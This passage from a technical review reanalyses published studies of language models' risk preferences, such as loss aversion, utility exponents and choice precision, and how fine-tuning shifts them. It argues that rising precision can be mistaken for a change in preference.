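Buchanan and Foster ran an experiment close to part of this design. They trained three otherwise identical models towards b = 0.0001 with κ at 1, 2 and 4, and the fitted k was 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. They list a fitted b only for the first, so the results do not show whether b stayed the same. Raising the precision also lowered the scores on the test with an added third option, from 0.948 to 0.857 and 0.496. If every menu shifted by the same amount, dividing by k would give shifts of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.28 in units of utility.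 On that assumption, the third option changed the relative values of the other two more in the more precise models, even after allowing for their higher precision.

The trained models generalised to menus they had not seen in training, but these menus had the same wording as the training menus, and their expected returns and standard deviations were all within the training range. Buchanan and Foster tried other wordings only on the original models. One of these lowered Llama 3.1 8B's b almost as much as training towards 0.0001 did, so it would be important to know whether the trained preferences hold under other wordings.

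The success also depends partly on using the same formula for training and fitting. The test shows that the estimator can recover large changes in b and k together when the formula is nearly right, but ordinary post-training may change a model's choices in ways the formula does not describe.

### Training on hard labels

Wang and colleagues trained six language models, once with SFT and once with DPO, on individual choices (hard labels) instead of target log-odds. To make the labels, they generated pairs of gambles and used a target utility function with the logistic rule to draw A or B for each pair.

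Three of the six targets used CRRA utility, with r = 1, r = 0.71 and r = −5 (strongly risk-seeking). Two used constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a, with a = 0.1 and a = 2. The sixth was a prospect-theory function with λ = 2.25, in which payoffs below 500 count as losses.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the six models. Accuracy is the share of new questions on which a trained model's answer matched the label. The ceiling is the accuracy of the target utility function. It is below 100% because the labels are drawn at random, so the label is sometimes the option with the lower target utility.

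| Target | SFT | DPO | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, r = 1 | 83.2% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| CRRA, r = 0.71 | 83.7% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| CRRA, r = −5 | 87.7% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| CARA, a = 0.1 | 79.2% | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| CARA, a = 2 | 80.0% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | 82.5% | 88.6% | 94.7% |

DPO was more accurate than SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. Accuracy also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With SFT towards CARA at a = 0.1, it ranged from 58% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 97% for Qwen2.5-MATH-7B.

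Training on hard labels can raise k even if the model already has the target's preferences. Suppose a fraction q of the labels for a certain kind of question are A, and the model chooses A with probability p. The SFT loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the log-odds gap is p − q, so training increases the gap as long as p is below q. If the model already chooses A 73% of the time and 95% of the labels are A, matching the labels roughly triples the gap. If all the labels are A, the slope never reaches zero and the gap grows for as long as training continues.

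DPO can raise precision even further. With random labels, its loss is lowest when

new gap = old gap + target gap/w

where the target gap is log(q/(1 − q)) and w is the penalty weight. At w = 0.1, a common setting, a target gap of 1 adds 10 to the old gap, so a model trained all the way to this solution would be far more precise than its target. In their description of the DPO data, Wang and colleagues define the chosen answer as the option with higher utility, which would mean that the labels were not random. In that case, the best gap is infinite. Real training stops earlier, but DPO's higher accuracy may still come partly from greater precision instead of a closer match to the target's preferences.

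The ceilings also suggest that the targets differed in precision. Labels for r = −5 almost always matched the target's preferred option, while labels for r = 1 differed from it about 6% of the time. Training towards r = −5 would therefore have favoured more precise choices as well as risk seeking.

### Why accuracy cannot show which parameter moved

The same rise in accuracy can have different causes. Suppose the label is always the riskier option on menu 1 and the safer one on menu 2, matching the choices of an agent with b = 0.01 and very high precision. The table shows two models that reach the same accuracy from different starting points.

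| | k before | b before | Accuracy before | k after | b after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only precision changes | 1 | 0.010 | 73% | 3 | 0.010 | 95% |
| Only preference changes | 3 | 0.0205 | 73% | 3 | 0.010 | 95% |

The difference is visible on the individual menus. Before training, the first model agrees with the labels 73% of the time on each menu. The second agrees 46% of the time on menu 1 and almost always on menu 2. Averaging over both menus hides the difference, but fitting k and b to each menu's choice rate would recover it.

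Accuracy also favors models that are too precise. If the target chooses A 90% of the time, a model that always chooses A matches 90% of the labels. A model that chooses A 90% of the time matches only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, although its preference and precision are both right. Wang and colleagues' sampling settings reduce this penalty because they make lopsided choices certain, but they also hide any further rise in k on those questions.

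Other results from the same experiments suggest that preferences changed. Wang and colleagues gave the DPO-trained models a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. For all six models, the score rose after training towards r = −5 and fell after training towards r = 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 22.7 before training, 28.1 after training towards r = −5, and 22.5 after training towards r = 1. A rise in precision alone should move a model's score in the same direction whichever target supplied the labels. However, the survey does not measure how far r moved, and training towards r = 0.71 and r = 1 gave scores within about one point of each other.

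The new preferences carried over to some other questions. On choices between four gambles, the DPO-trained models were 71% to 94% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing and ceilings between 84% and nearly 100%. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B on a questionnaire about everyday risks. The differences between targets were larger for financial risks than for ethical, social, recreational and health risks, probably because the training questions were all about money.

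## What published comparisons of model versions show

Researchers have fitted choice models to successive OpenAI models, to Olmo 3 checkpoints, and to base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Most of these fits estimate precision instead of fixing it, which avoids the simplest error, but less random choices could still explain some of the reported changes in preference. The studies rarely test this, so the reinterpretations here are mostly inferences from their published formulas and estimates.

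### Loss aversion in four OpenAI models

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which date from March 2023 to April 2025. Each model played 30 sessions of a 90-round game and was told to maximise its points. In each round it chose between a guaranteed amount and a coin flip, and was then told the result. Every two or three rounds it also rated its happiness. A third of the rounds involved only gains and another third only losses. In the rest, the model could take nothing or accept a coin flip that won 40, 45 or 75 points or lost between 0.2 and 2 times that amount.

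The study fitted five parameters to each session, namely a payoff exponent α for risk aversion, the loss-aversion parameter λ, the precision, an approach parameter, and an avoidance parameter. The approach parameter makes the agent accept or refuse some gambles regardless of their value in gain-only rounds, and the avoidance parameter does the same in loss-only rounds. Average λ fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1, and precision rose with each new model. The exponent did not differ significantly between models (p = 0.074), but a p-value this close to 0.05 is weak evidence that risk aversion stayed the same.

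*Developmental trajectories* suggests that newer models are trained more towards answers people find helpful, and that in a numerical task these usually have the higher expected value. Such training would explain a fall in λ to 1, but not to 0.57. The table shows what each value implies for the mixed bets if α is 1 and the agent makes no mistakes.

| λ | Largest acceptable loss, relative to the gain | Mixed bets accepted |
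|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.37 | 2 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 of 10, and indifferent to one |
| 0.57 | 1.75 | 9 of 10 |

With λ at 0.57, GPT-4.1 should usually accept a coin flip that wins 40 points or loses 54, even though the bet loses 7 points on average. This holds for every α the study allowed. GPT-4.1 gambled in close to 55% of all rounds, about as often as an agent that maximised expected value would, but the two could have accepted different bets. Acceptance rates for the bets with large losses would show whether GPT-4.1 gives losses less weight than gains.

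If it refuses those bets, something else must have lowered λ, possibly the loss-only rounds, where choices depend on the product of precision and λ. Marks and Vollberg used the same three kinds of question and warn that their λ partly reflects how consistently a model follows value in loss-only choices relative to gain-only ones.

For example, suppose a model is indifferent to a coin flip that wins or loses 20, which implies λ = 1, and that a utility difference of 10 produces a log-odds gap of 2 between two gains but only 1 between two losses. A least-squares fit to the three gaps gives λ = 0.8. The model weighs losses and gains equally when it trades them off, and the fitted λ is below 1 only because its choices between losses are less consistent.

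A similar effect could account for part of the fall across the OpenAI models. λ fell by a factor of 4.8 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. If precision rose by the same factor, the product of λ and precision stayed the same, and the newer model was more consistent about gains but not about losses. The approach and avoidance parameters complicate this because they also affect the gain-only and loss-only rounds. Fitting λ to the mixed rounds alone would remove the problem.

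The lower limit on λ is another reason for caution. The fit did not allow values below 0.5, so with an average of 0.57, at most four of GPT-4.1's 30 sessions could have had a λ of 1 or more. The low average therefore does not come from a few unusual sessions. But most of the estimates are so close to the limit that the limit may be determining them.

Lost randomness is unlikely to explain the whole change. If GPT-3.5 had a λ of 2.72, a rise in precision would have lowered its acceptance of mixed bets towards 2 in 10, but acceptance rose with each new model. Precision alone could explain the rise if GPT-3.5 had a true λ near 1 and chose almost at random, because acceptance would then rise from about 50% to 65%. A bet that wins 40 or loses 20 helps separate these cases. If GPT-3.5 usually refused it and GPT-4.1 usually accepted it, the trade-off between wins and losses probably changed. This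 evidence would be slightly weaker than in a one-question experiment, because each model saw the bet after different wins and losses.

Losing randomness can also change the avoidance parameter. Suppose a model accepts even the most attractive loss-only gamble only 70% of the time, which the formula represents as an avoidance of −0.3. Tripling every log-odds gap would raise that maximum to 93% and bring the parameter to −0.07 without changing any indifference point. *Developmental trajectories* reports weaker avoidance in GPT-4.1, and lost randomness could explain some of this. However, the approach parameter changed from negative in GPT-4o to positive in GPT-4.1, and rescaling the log-odds cannot reverse its sign.

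The paper and its supplement report neither the sampling temperature nor a parameter-recovery test. A recovery test matters because each fit estimates five parameters from only 90 choices.

Even a perfect fit could not show that post-training caused the changes, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, their context windows range from 16,000 to a million tokens, and all except GPT-3.5 accept images. The instruction to maximise points also affects the interpretation, because a model that follows instructions better would have a λ closer to 1 and a higher precision in this game, whatever it would choose without the instruction.

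Newer models do not appear to continue the trend. Marks and Vollberg tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano, and none had a λ below 0.88. In their main task, they asked each question in a separate prompt and did not reveal the results of the gambles, so the difference could come from the task as well as the models.

### Identical estimates from three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues tested nine Olmo 3 checkpoints from the Instruct and Think lines, so their study is much closer to a before-and-after comparison. For five of the Think checkpoints, they report the same payoff exponent (1.33), probability-weighting parameter (1.16), and precision (1,000 for both gains and losses). The five are the 7B model after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and the 32B model after each of the three stages.

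The agreement does not establish that these stages of training left risk preferences unchanged, because 1,000 is the highest precision the fit allowed and the choices are separated. The experiment used only three pairs of gambles, each in a gain and a loss version.

| Option A | Option B | Higher expected value (gain version) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with 33% probability | 96 with 34% probability | A |
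| 5,000 with 80% probability | 3,500 for certain | A |
| 7 with 10% probability | 4 with 20% probability | B |

The fitted values imply that all five checkpoints nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. Many other values imply the same choices. Without probability weighting, an agent prefers B in the last pair if

0.2 × 4^σ > 0.1 × 7^σ

where σ is the payoff exponent. This is true for any σ below 1.24. The first pair requires σ to be above 0.73 and the second requires it to be above 0.63. So every exponent from 0.73 to 1.24 explains all three choices, a range that includes both risk aversion and a taste for risk. The loss versions do not narrow it, because the formula treats gains and losses symmetrically.

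Probability weighting widens the range further. An exponent of 1.33 fits the choices if the weighting parameter is 1.16, and so does an exponent of 0.87 if the parameter is 0.81, the values Ge and colleagues report for GPT-5.1. Their 95% interval for that model's exponent, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes their own estimate, probably because the optimiser found one solution for the real answers and another for the simulated answers used to compute the interval. The gap between 0.87 and 1.33 is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.1 and Olmo 3 have different attitudes to risk.

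Marks and Vollberg found a similar result in a stock-trading task. GPT-5 nano in two prompt formats and Kimi K2.5 in one made identical choices, so the fits based on money were also identical. They do not interpret λ when the fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices correctly. A similar rule would probably have excluded the five Olmo estimates.

Extra questions could narrow the range. Without probability weighting, an agent with an exponent of 0.9 values a 50% chance of 100 at about 46, and one with an exponent of 1.1 values it at about 53. Offering guaranteed amounts between 46 and 53 would distinguish the two. Because the Think models reason before answering, an analyst would need many complete answers to each question.

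### A falling exponent in the Olmo Instruct line

Ge and colleagues also presented the gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. In this format, the estimates for the 7B Instruct line did change from stage to stage. The last column of the table is calculated from their fitted values for one gain question, a choice between 5,000 with 80% probability and 3,500 for certain. The calculation assumes they divided payoffs by the largest in the whole set, so 5,000 became 1.

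| Checkpoint | Payoff exponent | 95% interval | Precision for gains | Predicted choice of the riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.40 | 1.45–54.5 | 1.41 | 64% |
| DPO | 1.50 | 1.19–4.52 | 2.86 | 66% |
| Final | 1.25 | 1.08–1.66 | 4.80 | 68% |

The exponent fell during post-training while precision more than tripled, so the choice rate on this question barely changed. A high exponent makes the utility of 3,500 small relative to that of 5,000, which widens the difference between the options, so a lower precision produces the same choice rate. The exponents alone would suggest that post-training removed most of a strong taste for risk.

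The intervals also overlap, and Ge and colleagues conclude that neither DPO nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. Fitting all three checkpoints jointly, with the same exponent and weighting parameter but separate precisions, would test whether the data support any change in preference.

### What happened when precision was fixed

The same study contains an example of the fixed-precision error. As a check on their main results, Ge and colleagues refitted prospect theory with the precision fixed at 1 for everyone. The table compares these estimates with the main fit, which has no λ.

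| | Exponent, precision estimated | Exponent, precision fixed | λ, precision fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 391 | 3.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 338 | 4.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 277 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,000 |
| Human participants | 0.87 | 0.63 | 4.42 |

An exponent of 391 would mean an implausibly strong taste for risk. The choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500 shows how fixing precision at 1 produces such an estimate. On the same assumption about scaling, and without probability weighting, an exponent of 1 gives the two options utilities of 0.8 and 0.7, so the predicted chance of taking the riskier one is only 52%. An exponent of 391 reduces the utility of 3,500 to practically zero and raises the prediction to 69%. This is the highest probability the formula can give for this choice, but it is still too low for a model that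 almost always takes the riskier option.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fit instead accounted for the consistency of the choices by raising λ, the loss-aversion parameter, to its upper limit of 1,000. An analyst comparing these estimates would conclude that DeepSeek-R1 is strongly risk-seeking and Gemini 2.5 Pro is extremely loss-averse. When precision is estimated, however, their exponents differ by only 0.05.

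The fit described earlier, with λ and a single estimated precision, gave an exponent of 0.04 for the human participants. Its average error was no larger than the main fit's, but the main fit's predictions correlated more closely with the observed choice rates (0.79 against 0.67). With so few questions, this is only modest support for 0.87.

### Reasoning models and order effects

Ge and colleagues mainly conclude that language models trained for mathematical reasoning choose more consistently than conversational models do, and much more like an agent that maximises expected value. In the fits, the two kinds of model differ mostly in precision. For example, the exponent is 0.84 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and 0.85 for its mathematical counterpart, while precision rises from 57 to 1,000 for gains and from 0.01 to 403 for losses.

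This looks like lost randomness with little or no change in preference, although a low fitted precision can also come from position bias. The formula has no term for position, and every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would choose each gamble half the time. Its fitted precision would be close to zero even though its answers were completely predictable.

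The conversational models were strongly sensitive to the order of the options, while the reasoning models were nearly unaffected. Part of the rise in precision may therefore be a fall in position bias. Measuring choice rates separately for each order would show how much. If a conversational model gives nearly the same answer every time in one order and a different answer in the other, its answers were never very random, and training reduced its position bias.

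Ge and colleagues warn that their four-parameter model can have identification problems and produce estimates at the boundary of the parameter range, so they recommend relying on robust qualitative comparisons. That advice suits these data because the reasoning models' greater consistency also appears in the raw choices, whereas the differences in exponents depend on the fit.

### Prediction accuracy before and after instruction tuning

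Wang and colleagues, whose preference-training experiments appeared in the previous section, also tested the original models. They generated two sets of 10,000 choices between gambles, one with equal expected values and one with different expected values. They fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's answers and measured how often the best function predicted new answers. Accuracy was 69.6% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 93.9% for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding figures were 74.9% and 82.7%.

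Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models behave in line with standard utility functions, while base models seem to follow a more complicated pattern. They advise checking that a utility function fits well before interpreting its parameters. This is good advice, but accuracy is a poor measure of fit when the versions differ in randomness. They note that a probabilistic choice rule keeps accuracy below 100%, but they do not adjust the comparison for the possibility that this ceiling is lower for base models.

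Suppose a base model and its tuned version have identical preferences, but the log-odds gap on every question is 1 for the base model and 3 for the tuned one. The best prediction is always the option the model prefers. The table shows how often that prediction would be right, and how often the model would give the same answer if asked twice.

| Log-odds gap | Best possible accuracy | Same answer twice |
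|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

These ceilings are close to the two accuracies for Llama. A threefold rise in precision could therefore produce nearly all of the difference between those accuracies, even if the base model followed a utility function exactly.

With the temperature and top-p settings that Wang and colleagues used, an even smaller rise in precision is enough. A gap of 1 at τ = 1 gives an 81% chance of choosing the favored option, and a gap of 1.6 makes that choice certain, so a 60% rise in precision would take the best possible accuracy from 81% to 100%.

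Asking each question several times would show how much of the difference comes from randomness. If the base Llama repeats its answer about 60% of the time, 70% accuracy is close to the best any formula could achieve. If it repeats its answer 90% of the time, the utility functions are missing something systematic, which could be a position bias or a rule unrelated to utility.

Wang and colleagues also used different prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models and the others, which further complicates the comparison. Results from Marks and Vollberg suggest how large the effect of the prompt could be. Prospect theory predicted 93% of Kimi K2.5's choices when each question had its own prompt, but only 76% when the prompt also contained the model's earlier ratings and choices. That is a drop of 17 percentage points with no change to the model, compared with a difference of 24 points between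 the two versions of Llama.

### A base-model estimate that matches its prior

The best-fitting function for both versions of Llama was Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed for choices over time. For a single gamble it has four parameters, but only the risk-aversion coefficient determines which gamble is better. The other three affect the size of the utility difference and how strongly the model responds to it.

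The estimated coefficient is 0.91 for the base model and 3.53 for the instruction-tuned one. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that instruction tuning made Llama far more risk averse. The table compares the base model's estimates with Wang and colleagues' prior distributions, with standard deviations in brackets. They do not make this comparison themselves, and the prior means and standard deviations were calculated from the distributions they list.

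| Parameter | Prior | Estimate for base Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 0.80 (0.60) | 0.91 (0.59) |
| Elasticity of substitution | 1.00 (0.50) | 1.06 (0.51) |
| Discount factor | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.48 (0.19) |
| Choice sensitivity | 1.60 (1.21) | 1.52 (1.04) |

The base model's answers apparently gave the fit almost no information. The base model's coefficient of 0.91 mainly reflects the choice of prior, and a different prior would have produced a different "change" in risk aversion. The tuned model's answers, however, must have moved the estimate a long way, because the prior gave a coefficient above 3.5 a probability of less than 1 in 2,000.

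Surprisingly, the estimates stayed where they started despite the large set of questions. The base model's choices may have been too random or too biased towards one position to constrain the formula, or the sampling algorithm may have got stuck. Refitting with a prior centred on a risk aversion of 3 would be an easy check. If the base model's estimate moved to about 3, no one could use these data to tell whether instruction tuning changed its preferences.

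### Scores on a risk questionnaire

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance. The prompts were either neutral or told the model to act as an aggressive or a cautious investor. Each score in the table is an average over 20 runs.

| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
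| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

The tuned models have more extreme scores in both roles, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these models are easier to steer. Less random answering could also explain the scores, because random answers pull every score towards the average of the available options, just as they pull a count of safe choices towards 5.

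The three prompts allow a rough test of this explanation. If the base Llama had the tuned model's preferences but answered 64% of the questions at random, and those random answers averaged 25, its aggressive and cautious scores would exactly match the observed ones. Its neutral score would be 25.3, but the observed score is 27.8. For Qwen, the same calculation requires 29% random answers averaging 22.7 and predicts a neutral score of 22.7, compared with the observed 26.9.

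Lost randomness could explain the wider spread, but it does not explain the lower neutral scores. The two calculations also require different averages for random answers, but that average depends only on the questionnaire, so it should be the same for both models. Something besides random guessing must have changed, perhaps risk tolerance, the ability to play a role, or a habit of picking certain letters. Shuffling the order of the answers would help rule out the letter habit.

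### Ratings from a base model

Marks and Vollberg used ratings instead of choices, asking models how winning or losing various sums would feel on a scale from −50 to +50. When each sum had its own prompt, eight of the nine post-trained models rated a £1 gain more intensely than a £1 loss. To check whether post-training caused this, they looked at ratings from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. It showed the same asymmetry, with a fitted rating of 36.9 for a £1 gain and −28.3 for a £1 loss.

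Randomness is less of a problem for this comparison. If some of the base model's ratings were random and averaged zero, both numbers would shrink by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. The ratio is 1.3 for the base model and ranges from 0.9 to 3.1 for the post-trained models. These ratios show no sign that post-training created the asymmetry, though it may have changed the asymmetry's size in particular models.

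Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary. It comes from an earlier data set whose prompts had missing spaces and did not state the 50% probability of winning. The provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test. They also collected the base model's choices between gambles, but used them only to plan the size of the main experiment. Those choices are public, so an analyst could fit λ and precision to them. To estimate the effect of post-training, the analyst would also need choices from the instruction-tuned version of the same 405B model, given the same questions and prompts.
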